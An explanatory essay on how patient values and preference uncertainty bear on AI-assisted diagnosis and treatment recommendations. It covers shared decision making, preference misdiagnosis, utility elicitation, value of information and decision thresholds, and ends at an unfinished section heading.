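# Patient values and preference uncertainty in AI-assisted clinical recommendations

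## What are patient preferences, and when does good care depend on them?

Patient preferences are how people rank the treatments, tests and outcomes open to them. In much of medicine, differences in these rankings hardly matter because one option is best for nearly everyone. In other cases, several options are medically reasonable, each with its own benefits, risks and burdens. The right choice for one patient can then be wrong for another with the same disease and test results. Doctors have struggled with this for decades, and the problem now also affects artificial intelligence (AI) systems that suggest diagnoses and treatments. A system can have the medical evidence right but lack the information about what the patient cares about that is needed to choose between the options.

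### Values, preferences and beliefs

A person's *values* are what matters to them in life and health, such as living longer, staying independent or avoiding pain. A *preference* is a ranking of particular options or outcomes. It follows from the person's values and their *beliefs* about what each option will do. Those beliefs can be wrong.

Stable angina shows why the difference between values and preferences matters. Angina is chest pain from narrowed heart arteries, and doctors call it stable when it comes on predictably with effort. Patients can manage it with drugs alone, or a cardiologist can also open the artery from inside with a small balloon, which is called percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI). *Patients' preferences matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012), a report for the health policy charity the King's Fund, states that 88% of patients believed PCI would lower their risk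 of a heart attack. Trial evidence from 2007 had shown that it does not. A patient who wants above all to avoid a heart attack might therefore ask for PCI. That preference is sincere, but it rests on a false belief, so granting the request does nothing for what the patient cares about most.

A patient's preference may change when a mistaken belief behind it is corrected. In a randomised trial in Toronto that Mulley and his co-authors cite, a decision aid (material that sets out the options and their likely results) reduced the share of angina patients who preferred PCI or bypass surgery from 75% to 58%. Those 58% were not necessarily confused, since PCI can relieve chest pain and someone who badly wants to climb stairs in comfort may reasonably choose it.

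Treating angina of this kind is a *preference-sensitive decision*, a choice between medically reasonable options in which the best one depends on the patient's preferences. Treating early prostate cancer is another. Many of these tumours grow slowly, so a man can have surgery or radiotherapy now, or he can have regular monitoring and accept treatment only if the cancer advances. Treatment now brings a risk of incontinence, impotence or bowel trouble. Monitoring delays those harms and may avoid them altogether, but it involves repeated tests, some risk that the cancer spreads, and years of knowing that it is there. Men differ widely in how much the waiting would trouble them. Bacterial meningitis, by contrast, can kill within a day, and antibiotics usually cure it. Hardly anyone would want to leave it untreated, so the diagnosis is enough to settle the treatment.

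### Four kinds of preference uncertainty

Preference uncertainty means not knowing a patient's preferences. In the simplest case, the patient has an *unstated* preference, one that nobody has heard. According to Mulley and colleagues, many elderly people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, are far warier of blood thinners than their doctors imagine, because they fear a bleed that is hard to stop. Doctors might learn this by asking one question. But most of the women Lee and colleagues (2014) surveyed about chemotherapy for early breast cancer reported that no one had asked what they preferred.

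Other preferences are *unformed*. A man who has just learned that he has prostate cancer has probably never compared the risk of incontinence with the worry of an untreated tumour, so if his doctor asks which he would rather have, his answer will be partly improvised. Patients can usually say more about outcomes than about treatments, as Mulley and his co-authors observe, so a patient may be able to say "I want to stay active" long before he can say "I want the operation". They also cite a study of planning for advanced dementia in which 22% of patients preferred less intensive care after a prompt to think carefully about what they valued.

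A preference can also be *unstable*, changing with time, health or the wording of the question. A person with asthma may rank an inhaler's side effects differently after living with them for six months. Even over a few weeks, some priorities are more stable than others. Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring decision quality*, asked breast cancer survivors to rate several goals from 0 to 10 and repeated the questions with some of them about four weeks later. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the two sets of answers was 0.87 for keeping the breast but only 0.61 for avoiding the hassle of radiation. These women had made their decisions two or three years earlier, and someone in the first week after a diagnosis could well be less consistent.

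Finally, a preference may be *out of reach*. A patient who is unconscious after a stroke or in the late stages of dementia may have held firm views for years but can no longer express them, so a surrogate, often a relative, has to decide. Repeating the question does not help in this case. It also helps little when a preference is unformed, because the patient needs information and time to think before forming one.

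### Shared decision making

Medicine's main response is shared decision making, in which the clinician explains the medical evidence, the patient explains what matters to them, and they choose together. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, BMJ, 2012) describes it as three conversations.

In *team talk*, the doctor explains that there is more than one reasonable option, that the best one depends on what the patient cares about, and that the patient won't have to decide alone. This can take effort, because many patients arrive expecting instructions. In *option talk*, the doctor describes the risks, benefits and side effects of each option, including doing nothing for now where feasible. The doctor watches how the patient reacts, because any wish the patient states at this stage reflects only what they know so far.

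*Decision talk* depends on how close the patient is to a decision. If a well-informed patient makes a choice that fits their stated priorities, the doctor supports it. If the choice conflicts with those priorities, the doctor points this out and they review the options again. If the patient asks "What should I do?", the doctor checks what matters most to them, makes a recommendation and asks whether it feels right. A doctor who does not yet understand the patient's priorities should say so and keep asking.

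The recommendation therefore rests on what the three authors call a preference diagnosis: the doctor's inference of what the patient would choose if fully informed. They advise doctors to put aside what they would want for themselves or for a spouse, to start from data on what similar patients have wanted, and then to revise that first guess in conversation. (Such data were "sparse to non-existent" in 2012, by their own account.) Their King's Fund report sets the idea out as a formula. Doctors tend to work as though

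*T* = *f*(*D*),

where the treatment *T* depends only on the diagnosis *D*. The authors would replace this with

*T* = *f*(*D*<sub>M</sub>, *D*<sub>P</sub>),

in which *D*<sub>M</sub> is the medical diagnosis and *D*<sub>P</sub> the preference diagnosis. They suggest treating the two as equally important, which is a rule of thumb and not something they measured.

### Preference misdiagnosis and why it goes unnoticed

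If the second term is wrong, the patient suffers a *preference misdiagnosis*: a treatment recommended or given on a mistaken view of what the patient would want if informed. Mulley and colleagues illustrate this with two women. Linda, who is 58 and healthy, has surgery for breast cancer. The pathologist then finds no cancer in the tissue; someone had mixed up the biopsy results. The hospital opens an inquiry, and Linda considers suing. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, does have breast cancer. Her mastectomy (removal of the whole breast) goes smoothly. Afterwards, a friend her age mentions that she declined surgery and took hormone therapy to slow her own cancer, expecting to die of something else first. Susan realises that she would have done the same, but she tells no one and no action follows.

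Linda and Susan both had an operation they did not need. A pathologist found the error in Linda's case by comparing the diagnosis with the tissue. Finding the error in Susan's case would require comparing her treatment with the choice she would have made if she had known her options, but she never made that choice. Her surgeon saw a confirmed cancer and a good recovery, and a patient in her position may never learn that there was an alternative.

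Asking patients later whether they have regrets may not expose the error either. Sepucha and colleagues compared women whose breast surgery matched their goals with women whose surgery did not. The two groups were almost equally confident in their decision (9.12 and 9.07 out of 10), and 91% and 85% would have made the same choice again, a difference that chance could explain. Because nearly everyone was content, any difference between the groups would have been hard to detect.

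Susan regrets her operation after talking with a friend, but hindsight can cause regret even when a fully informed patient would have chosen the operation. Because Susan is an illustration, we can stipulate that she would have refused it if fully informed. Nobody could be sure of this with a real patient, which makes it hard to measure how often preference misdiagnosis happens.

### How good are the figures?

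Both of the 2012 publications report that doctors believe 71% of breast cancer patients rate keeping their breast as a top priority, while only 7% of patients do. The figures come from a project to develop questionnaires about treatment decisions, and the samples seem to have been very small. According to the *Decision Quality Instrument User Guide* (2013), the developers asked a convenience sample of 14 patients and 15 clinical experts to rate the candidate facts and goals for the surgery questionnaire, so 7% of the patients would be one woman.

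Mulley and colleagues also report that doctors believe 96% of patients considering chemotherapy put living as long as possible among their top priorities, while 59% actually do. In a chemotherapy paper also titled *Measuring decision quality*, Lee and colleagues had 17 patients and 27 providers rate the items at the outset. The percentages match 10 of the 17 patients and 26 of the 27 providers, so the 96% looks like the share of providers who rated the goal highly, not doctors' estimate of how many patients would. *Decision Making about Breast Cancer Treatment* (Lee, Levin and Sepucha, 2008) supports this reading, since it describes survivors and providers each rating how important a list of items was to patients' decisions. If the 71% has the same origin, the claim as usually worded is wrong as well as too precise.

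Later work does not support the 7% figure. Sepucha's team asked 440 women who had had early breast cancer to pick their top three goals. At least 30% chose keeping the breast, and the same was true of every other goal on the list except avoiding the hassle of radiation. The women were looking back about two and a half years, so their priorities may have changed. The team did not ask doctors to guess the women's answers, so the doctors' side of the gap remains untested.

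The evidence supports a milder version of the claim. Most women with early breast cancer can choose between mastectomy and lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and is usually followed by radiation, and on average they live equally long either way. Patients in *The Quality of Decisions about Breast Cancer Surgery* were much more likely to recall hearing the advantages of lumpectomy than those of mastectomy (86.1% against 50.4%). Yet *Which eligible breast conservation patients choose mastectomy* (2011) reports that 44 of 125 women chose mastectomy after using a decision aid, and nearly all of the 125 understood that it would not lengthen their lives. A surgeon who assumed that every patient wanted to keep her breast would have been wrong about roughly a third of these women, and one who had read about the 7% and assumed that every patient wanted mastectomy would have been wrong about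 the other two thirds.

A treatment can match a woman's stated goals without being the one she would have chosen if she had known the facts. In Sepucha's later analysis, 89% of the women had the operation that their goals predicted, but only 57% of the patients knew that survival was the same for both operations. The researchers also built their prediction from the goals and operations of these same women, some of whom may have come to value what they had already chosen.

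Trials provide stronger evidence, because chance decides who gets the extra help. Mulley and his co-authors describe a British randomised trial of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding, in which 48% had surgery under usual care and 38% did when they received a decision aid and an interview to clarify their preferences. The extra help therefore changed the treatment of at least ten women in a hundred, since switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Because it included the interview, the drop can't be attributed to information alone. The same paper also cites a review of 11 trials in which demand for major elective surgery fell by 20% once patients were well informed.

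Results for single conditions are more mixed. For benign enlargement of the prostate, 40% fewer men preferred surgery after learning about its sexual side effects, but that study was observational. A small randomised trial found a drop of the same size and a later British one found an increase, but neither result was statistically significant. The King's Fund report mentions these trials in a footnote, and the BMJ article leaves them out. (Mulley received royalties from a distributor of decision aids, as both publications disclose.) Among patients with back pain, those who were better informed chose surgery less often for a slipped disc, which tends to heal without it (32% versus 47%), and more often for a narrowed spinal canal, which does not (39% versus 29%). That is what one would expect if the patients were using the information. All this is good evidence that many people choose differently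 once someone has explained the options and asked what they want, but it does not give a rate of preference misdiagnosis for medicine as a whole or for any one disease.

### AI advice in late 2026

AI-assisted recommendations take several forms. Clinicians use decision support, software that gives them information or recommendations about a particular patient. This software increasingly runs on large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and converse. Patients put their questions directly to chatbots and to health products such as Copilot Health, which Microsoft AI expects to improve with a model it is creating with the Mayo Clinic (*Our values in operation*). A few systems issue prescriptions themselves, but only for a narrow set of conditions and drugs.

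AI models have quickly become better at diagnosis. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and at decisions about managing care (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). In October, Microsoft published results in *Science* for its Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, which it tested on simulated cases rather than in consultations with live patients. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8% (*Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate*, 2026). The tests MAI-DxO chose would have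 cost an estimated third to half as much as those the physicians chose (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*).

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of diagnosis in which a doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders medical tests. One model, which holds the full case file, releases only the findings requested. Another scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published answer, and a separate component adds up the price of the tests. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, on the grounds that the patient's care would then be much the same as with a perfect answer.

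The only measures of success are accuracy and cost, and neither accounts for the patient's preferences. That is defensible for a test of diagnosis, but the scoring rule keeps the older formula, in which the right diagnosis leads to the right treatment, so Susan's surgeon would have received a perfect score. In MAI-DxO, one model plays a panel of five doctors who track the likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, hold down costs and check for errors. None is assigned to find out what the patient wants. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider discomfort, invasiveness and risk to the patient. They use price as a rough stand-in for these burdens, but a lumbar puncture costs the same whether or not the patient dreads the needle.

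## How should a recommendation change when the patient's preferences are uncertain?

Decision analysis tries to measure directly how much a patient would give up to avoid a procedure such as a lumbar puncture, which can't be inferred from the procedure's price. The analyst lists the options and their possible outcomes, estimates how likely each outcome is, and gives each one a *utility*, a number for how good it is for the patient. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) explains that this separates the probability of an outcome from the value the patient attaches to it. Doctors' advice often combines the two without distinguishing them.

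### Expected utility

Take a disease that doctors can treat with surgery or with medication. (The numbers are invented.) Surgery cures 80% of patients and leaves the other 20% with a lasting complication. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, patients rate the cure at 1 and life with the complication at 0.5. The *expected utility* of surgery is the average of these ratings, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

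0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

No single patient ends up at 0.90. It is the average result for a large group who all choose surgery.

Medication controls the disease with no risk of the complication, but it makes everyone who takes it tired. Half of patients hardly mind and rate life on the drug at 0.95. The other half have jobs or families that demand a lot of energy, and they rate it at 0.75. Both groups feel equally tired, so the difference in ratings comes from their values.

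In general, if option *d* leads to outcome *s* with probability Pr(*s* | *d*), and the patient gives that outcome the utility *u*(*s*), then

EU(*d*, *u*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> Pr(*s* | *d*) × *u*(*s*).

Under expected utility theory, the patient should choose the option with the highest total. Patients who hardly mind the tiredness should therefore take the medication (0.95, against 0.90 for surgery), and those who mind it a lot should have surgery (0.90, against 0.75 for the medication).

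### How to measure a utility

In the *standard gamble*, an interviewer asks the patient to imagine a pill that would cure the tiredness with probability *p* and otherwise cause a painless death. The interviewer varies *p* until the patient has no preference between taking the pill and living with the tiredness. Since full health counts as 1 and death as 0, the utility of living with the tiredness is then *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, or *p*. A patient whose utility is 0.95 would accept up to a 5% risk of death to be rid of the tiredness, and one whose utility is 0.75 would accept up to 25%.

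The *time trade-off* replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The patient imagines living ten years with the condition and says how many years they would give up to spend the rest in full health. Someone who would give up *y* years has a utility of (10 − *y*)/10, so giving up six months gives a utility of 0.95 and giving up two and a half years gives 0.75. Analysts often multiply the utility by the length of life to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so that four years at 0.75 count the same as three years in full health.

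### When only the average counts

A clinician who has not asked about a patient's preferences does not know how much the patient values each treatment. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) treats the patient's utility as a random quantity, with a probability for each value it might take. In the example, medication has an even chance of being worth 0.95 or 0.75 to the next patient, which averages 0.85. Surgery is worth 0.90, so a clinician who has not asked should advise surgery for everyone.

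The average is enough here because utilities enter the formula only through multiplication and addition. If E stands for the average over everything the patient's utilities might be, then

E[EU(*d*, *u*)] = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> Pr(*s* | *d*) × E[*u*(*s*)].

If every patient rated life on the drug at exactly 0.85, the advice would still be surgery, with the same expected utility of 0.90, but nobody would get the wrong treatment. In the original example, half of the patients have surgery even though they would be 0.05 better off with the drug. If the clinician has to choose now and can learn nothing more, the difference between the two cases should not change the recommendation. Uncertainty about preferences affects the right course of action only when the clinician can ask, wait or start with something reversible.

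This result assumes that patients' utilities are measured on a common scale. A utility function represents how one person ranks gambles, and multiplying the whole function by a positive number leaves that ranking unchanged. In the example, the contented patients gain 0.05 from medication compared with surgery, and the others lose 0.15. If the analyst multiplied the contented patients' utilities by four, their gain would become 0.20 and the average would favour medication, even though no patient's preferences had changed. Boutilier (2003) shows that averaging over possible utility functions is sensitive to choices of this kind. Setting death at 0 and full health at 1 for everybody fixes the scale, but this convention assumes that the difference in utility between death and full health is the same for each person, which patients' choices between gambles cannot confirm.

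### What an answer is worth

If the clinician could learn each patient's type for certain, half of patients would take the medication at 0.95 and half would have surgery at 0.90, an average of 0.925. Perfect knowledge of preferences is therefore worth 0.025 per patient compared with giving everyone surgery.

Real answers are less reliable. Suppose a question about tiredness identifies each type correctly 80% of the time. Among patients whose answer points to medication, 80% will rate life on the drug at 0.95 and 20% at 0.75, for an average of 0.91. That is just above the rating for surgery, so these patients should take the drug and the rest should have surgery. The overall average rises by 0.005 to 0.905, so the question is worth a fifth as much as a perfect one.

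If answers to the question are right only 70% of the time, medication averages 0.89 even among patients whose answers favour it, compared with 0.90 for surgery. The clinician should then advise surgery whatever the patient says, so asking the question does not improve the recommendation. The two treatments are equal for these patients when the answers are 75% accurate, because medication then averages 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.90.

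The general formula for the value of asking question *q* is

VOI(*q*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> Pr(*r*) × max<sub>*d*</sub> E[*U*<sub>*d*</sub> | *r*] − max<sub>*d*</sub> E[*U*<sub>*d*</sub>],

where *r* runs over the possible answers and *U*<sub>*d*</sub> is the utility of option *d*. The first term is the average result if the clinician hears the answer and then picks the best option. The second is the result of picking now. The difference is never negative, since a clinician can always disregard an answer, but asking also takes time and effort, and the analyst has to subtract those.

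Patients can sometimes learn more about their preferences by trying a treatment than by answering a question. Medication allows this because patients can stop taking it, whereas surgery can't be undone. If everyone starts on medication and those who hate the tiredness switch to surgery after a month, half stay at 0.95 and the other half get 0.90 − *c*, where *c* is their loss from a tiring month and any harm from the delay. The average is 0.925 − *c*/2, which beats immediate surgery as long as *c* is below 0.05. If *c* is 0.02, the average is 0.915, better than asking the 80% question. The plan works only if patients can judge the drug after a month and surgery remains as safe and effective as before. It suits people who have never felt this kind of tiredness and could only guess how much they would mind it.

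### Evidence from prostate cancer

Early prostate cancer is the best-studied real example. In *Decision Analysis Using Individual Patient Preferences to Determine Optimal Treatment*, Sommers, Beard and colleagues compared surgery, external radiation, implanted radioactive seeds and watchful waiting. They asked 156 men in the Boston area who had not yet had treatment to answer time trade-off questions. On average, the men rated life with erectile dysfunction at 0.92, but a tenth rated it at 0.70 or lower. About one in six would not give up any time to avoid any of the conditions, including cancer that had spread.

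For 30% of the men, the best treatment differed from the best one for a man with the same age and tumour but average preferences. If treated according to average preferences, those men would each have lost 0.13 QALYs, or about a month and a half in full health. Averaged over the whole sample, the loss is about two weeks per man, which is a rough estimate of the value of knowing their preferences perfectly.

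Preferences often determined which treatment was best for older men and for those with low-risk tumours. For men under 70 with more aggressive tumours, surgery and external radiation were better than the other two options regardless of preferences, so asking about side effects could at most have helped these men choose between surgery and radiation. Many of the inputs came from observational studies, and the results were sensitive to the assumed rates of cancer spread and erectile dysfunction.

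In an earlier analysis, *The danger of applying group-level utilities in decision analyses* (1998), Cowen, Miles and colleagues estimated that group averages misrepresented 25% to 48% of men, depending on tumour grade. The average loss was as high as 1.7 QALYs, more than ten times the Boston figure. The two teams roughly agree on how often the average misleads, but their estimates of the harm differ too much to treat either as settled.

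Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, estimated the value of choosing the most cost-effective treatment for each 65-year-old man with prostate cancer in the United States at about $70 million a year, counting both health effects and treatment costs. Finding the single treatment that was most cost-effective on average was worth only $0.7 million. Nearly all of the $70 million disappeared when insurance kept differences in cost from affecting the choice of treatment.

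### Choosing the next question

Asking patients about their preferences is difficult when a decision has many possible outcomes. Chajewska and colleagues studied prenatal testing, where a woman decides whether to be tested for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome and then, depending on the result, whether to end the pregnancy. The tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Clinicians had been recommending testing to all women over 35, regardless of how the women viewed these risks. The model had 108 outcomes, and a standard gamble requires a series of questions for each, so measuring a woman's preferences for all of them would be exhausting.

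Their program asks only what it needs:

1. It starts with a probability distribution over the woman's utilities, estimated from earlier patients. (Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, cover that estimation.)
2. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility under that distribution.
3. It estimates how much the woman would lose on average by following this strategy and not the one that is truly best for her. If the loss is below a set threshold, the program recommends the strategy and stops.
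4. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution with her answer and returns to step 2.

Each question tests only whether a utility is above or below a cut-off, so exact utilities are unnecessary. The three researchers proved that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable cut-off is always a point where two strategies tie. In the surgery example that point is 0.90, so the question would be whether the patient would take a pill that cures the tiredness but carries a 10% risk of death. A patient whose utility is 0.95 would refuse it, and one whose utility is 0.75 would accept.

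The researchers tested the program on utilities recorded from 51 pregnant women in an earlier study. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04. The worst loss, however, was 0.28, more than a quarter of the scale. The tighter threshold cut the worst loss to 0.087 but raised the average number of questions to between 5.9 and 9.0. The cut-offs in the questions were on average 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference, which makes a question easier to answer. But the answers came from the recorded utilities, so the test did not allow for women misunderstanding a question or changing their minds. A patient whose values are unlike those of the earlier women could also receive a recommendation too soon, because the program would start by assigning almost no probability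 to values like hers.

A subtler flaw is that the program assesses the value of each question separately. Suppose that the drug also requires monthly blood tests, and that it is worth 0.95 to the half of patients who mind neither the tiredness nor the tests and 0.75 to everyone else. A patient who doesn't mind one has a 70% chance of not minding the other. A favourable answer about tiredness then raises the average for medication to only 0.89. Surgery remains the advice, so that question has no value on its own, and neither does the question about blood tests. The program would therefore ask neither. Yet two favourable answers would show that medication is worth 0.95 to the patient, and asking both questions is worth 0.025.

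Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, constructed a case of this kind with seven possible decisions, in which the one-step method asks nothing and settles for the safe option. His solution is to plan the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the patient's utilities. Each question has a cost, each answer may be wrong, and making a recommendation ends the interview. If *P* is the current probability distribution over the patient's utilities and *P*<sub>*r*</sub> is the distribution after answer *r*, the value of being at *P* is

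V(*P*) = max { max<sub>*d*</sub> EU(*d*, *P*), max<sub>*q*</sub> [ −*c*(*q*) + Σ<sub>*r*</sub> Pr(*r* | *q*, *P*) × V(*P*<sub>*r*</sub>) ] },

leaving out a discount factor that Boutilier applies to later steps. The first part inside the braces is the value of recommending something now. The second is the value of asking the best question, paying its cost *c*(*q*) and carrying on from there. Because V appears on both sides, the formula counts what a question makes possible later.

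The penalty for asking a question matters as much as the foresight. Boutilier's experiments set it between 0.01 and 0.08 per question. At 0.08, the penalty would be more than three times the value of even a perfect question in the surgery example. He offers no way to measure this penalty for a real patient, and his early program sometimes looped or asked nonsensical questions because it approximated the values too crudely.

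### Choosing without probabilities

All of this requires a probability for each thing the patient might want. For a rare disease or a new treatment there may be no earlier patients to supply one. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, give a rule for a system that knows only the range in which the utilities lie. The *regret* of an option is how much worse it is than the best option for that patient. If *C* is the set of utility functions that the patient might have, the maximum regret of *d* is

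MR(*d*, *C*) = max<sub>*u* in *C*</sub> [ max<sub>*d*′</sub> EU(*d*′, *u*) − EU(*d*, *u*) ],

and the rule picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest.

If medication could be worth anything from 0.75 to 0.95, the most a patient could lose by having surgery is 0.05 and the most they could lose by taking medication is 0.15. Minimax regret favours surgery, as expected utility did. If 90% of patients hardly mind the tiredness, medication averages 0.93 and expected utility favours it, but minimax regret still favours surgery because the range has not changed. This caution makes sense when nobody knows the proportions. When the 90% figure is reliable, it means operating on nine patients who would prefer medication for every one who is spared a larger loss.

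Wang and Boutilier also use regret to choose questions. Asking whether medication is worth more than 0.90 removes all regret, since either answer settles which option is better. In larger problems, a strategy that judges each question by its less helpful answer can reach a point where regret remains but no question is guaranteed to reduce it. The strategy that performed best in their tests weighted the two answers by how likely they were, which reintroduced some probabilities.

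*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) compared plans based on average preference weights with plans that guarded against the worst case over a range of weights. The two approaches led to different choices in 10 of 16 comparisons for scheduling outpatient appointments and in 5 of 6 for organising an emergency department.

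The weights in that study came from large language models playing patients, clinicians and managers, and were unreliable. When the models chose between pairs of emergency department plans, their choices depended largely on which plan came first. The plans' waiting times and opening hours clearly helped to predict the choice in only two of six combinations of model and role. The study concerned hospital management, not treatment, but its results are a reason to ask patients for their preferences rather than let a model invent them.

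### When the measurements disagree

The calculations can only be as good as the utilities used in them. Elkin, Cowen and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Assessment Method Affects Decision-Analytic Recommendations*, measured the preferences of 63 men in different ways and entered the results into a model that chose between prostate surgery and watchful waiting. Switching from the time trade-off to a mathematically adjusted rating scale changed the recommendation for 21% to 52% of the men. In Cowen's earlier analysis, replacing men's own utilities with the group average changed the recommendation about as often, which suggests that a poor measurement may mislead as often as not asking patients at all.

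Some of the disagreement has known causes. The standard gamble usually gives higher utilities than the time trade-off. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, had 99 students value three health states by both methods. They also measured how strongly each student disliked losses, misjudged probabilities and discounted distant years of life. After they corrected for these tendencies, the two methods no longer differed significantly for any of the three states. This is encouraging, but both methods could still be wrong, because there is no known true utility to check them against.

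In Lipman, Brouwer and Attema's *What is it going to be, TTO or SG?* (2020), respondents generally thought the time trade-off reflected their views better than the standard gamble. When they could adjust their valuations, they lowered them on average. But time trade-off results can depend on the time horizon. In *The time horizon matters* (2015), by Matza, Boye and colleagues, utilities for arthritis tended to fall when the researchers used the number of years people expected to live instead of the usual ten.

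A review by Balázs and Brodszky (2026), *Do we agree on health state outcomes?*, shows why this matters more for one patient than for a health service. Across 12 studies, the average difference between the time trade-off and other measures was only about 0.01, but nine of the studies reported poor agreement or none. The average is small because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A health service setting a budget can tolerate such errors, but for a single patient, an error of 0.10 could lower a value from 0.95 to 0.85 and change the advice from medication to surgery.

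Decision analysts reply that such errors often don't change the advice. They can rerun the calculation with every plausible value, and if medication stays above 0.90 throughout, the exact number doesn't matter. They can also treat an answer as partly unreliable, as Boutilier does, and give it less weight. This works for random mistakes but not for a method that biases everyone's answers in the same direction. Yu and colleagues add that measuring probabilities and utilities is useful even when both remain uncertain. A doctor who skips the measurement still has to assume something about what the patient wants, and nobody else can inspect that assumption. This is a good reason to do the calculation, but a weak reason to let a single measurement decide a close case.

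### When the patient has no ranking

Expected utility also assumes that the patient can rank all the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that people cannot compare as one of four major challenges to the theory. Suppose a patient cannot choose between years of tiredness and a risky operation. If she were indifferent, valuing the two equally, any small improvement to the operation, such as a slightly shorter hospital stay, should make her prefer surgery. If it doesn't, she has no settled ranking of the two.

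When a patient cannot rank surgery against medication, an analyst can represent her uncertainty with a range, such as a value of 0.80 to 0.88 for medication. Surgery is then the better option at every value in the range, so the missing ranking doesn't affect the recommendation. If the range is 0.80 to 0.95, minimax regret will still produce a recommendation, but it assumes that she has a ranking nobody has found yet, and naming one best option is more precise than her preferences are. Pressing her for a number may only make her invent one, whereas a month on the drug might help her form a preference.

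### A likely match is not consent

Even an accurate guess about what a patient wants does not give a doctor permission to act on it. If a system is 80% sure that a patient would hardly mind the tiredness, medication scores slightly higher than surgery, 0.91 to 0.90. But one in five such patients would be better off with surgery, and the other four have not yet agreed to medication. Yu and colleagues note that applying a group's utilities to an individual raises a problem of autonomy, since the individual's may differ. This problem would remain even if the system were 99% sure. Asking a question whose answer is right only 70% of the time has no value in the calculation, because the value of information covers only how much an answer improves the recommendation. The doctor must still explain both options and ask the patient to choose.

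An analyst could respond by adding a utility for having a say in the decision, since many patients value that and leaving it out would understate the benefit of asking them. But a large enough medical benefit could then outweigh the patient's consent. Sommers and colleagues make a more modest claim. They did not use their model in the care of actual patients, and they describe similar tools as meant to "supplement but not supplant" conversations between patients and doctors. Used that way, a score of 0.91 for medication against 0.90 for surgery gives the doctor a slight reason to suggest medication first, and the patient remains free to choose surgery.

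## How do a patient's values affect diagnosis?

In the surgery example, the clinician already knew which disease the patient had. Often the clinician is still unsure and has to decide whether a scan looks suspicious enough for a biopsy, or whether to order a scan at all. A patient's values affect how likely cancer has to be before a biopsy is worthwhile, though not whether a lump is cancer. A "positive" mammogram result from an AI system therefore depends on both an estimated probability of disease and a *decision threshold*, the probability above which acting is better than not acting.

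### The decision threshold

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, brought this idea into medicine in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate their definitions. The net benefit *B* is how much better off treatment leaves someone who has the disease. The net harm *H* is how much worse off it leaves someone who does not. If the probability of disease is *p*, acting is better on average when

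*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

The two sides are equal at the threshold

*p*\* = *H*/(*H* + *B*).

Suppose two women have mammograms that each suggest a 10% risk of cancer. The first has young children and dreads a missed cancer, so she values the benefit of a biopsy if she has cancer (*B*) at 19 times its harm if she does not (*H*). Her threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, so she should have the biopsy. The second has had bad experiences in hospital and minds an unnecessary procedure much more. Her *B* is only 4 times *H*, so her threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and she should not have the biopsy. Among 100 women at this risk, 10 have cancer and 90 do not. If *H* is one unit, biopsies for all 100 would bring 190 units of benefit and 90 units of harm by the first woman's values, but only 40 units of benefit for the same harm by the second's. A second radiologist who confirmed the 10% risk would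 not change either decision.

*B* and *H* mix medical facts with values, but an analyst can separate the two. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a stroke or serious bleed in 1% of the people who take it. If both harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking for patients once their heart attack risk exceeds 0.01/0.10, or 10%. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply this figure by how bad the patient considers the side effect compared with the disease. Someone who thinks a stroke is twice as bad as a heart attack has a threshold of 20%, even though the drug works the same for them.

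### When to test

According to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a doctor who has a test available should use it only when the probability of disease is between two thresholds, where the result can change whether to treat. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing when the probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing when it is above the upper one.

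Both thresholds depend on the patient's values. Take a harmless test that gives the right answer for 90% of people with the disease and 90% of people without it. For a patient whose *B* is 4 times *H*, testing is worthwhile when the probability of disease is between about 3% and 69%. For a second patient, whose *B* is 19 times *H*, the range is about 0.6% to 32%. At a probability of 50%, the first patient should have the test and the second should go straight to treatment, because even after a negative result the disease would be likely enough to justify treating the second patient.

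### One operating point for everyone

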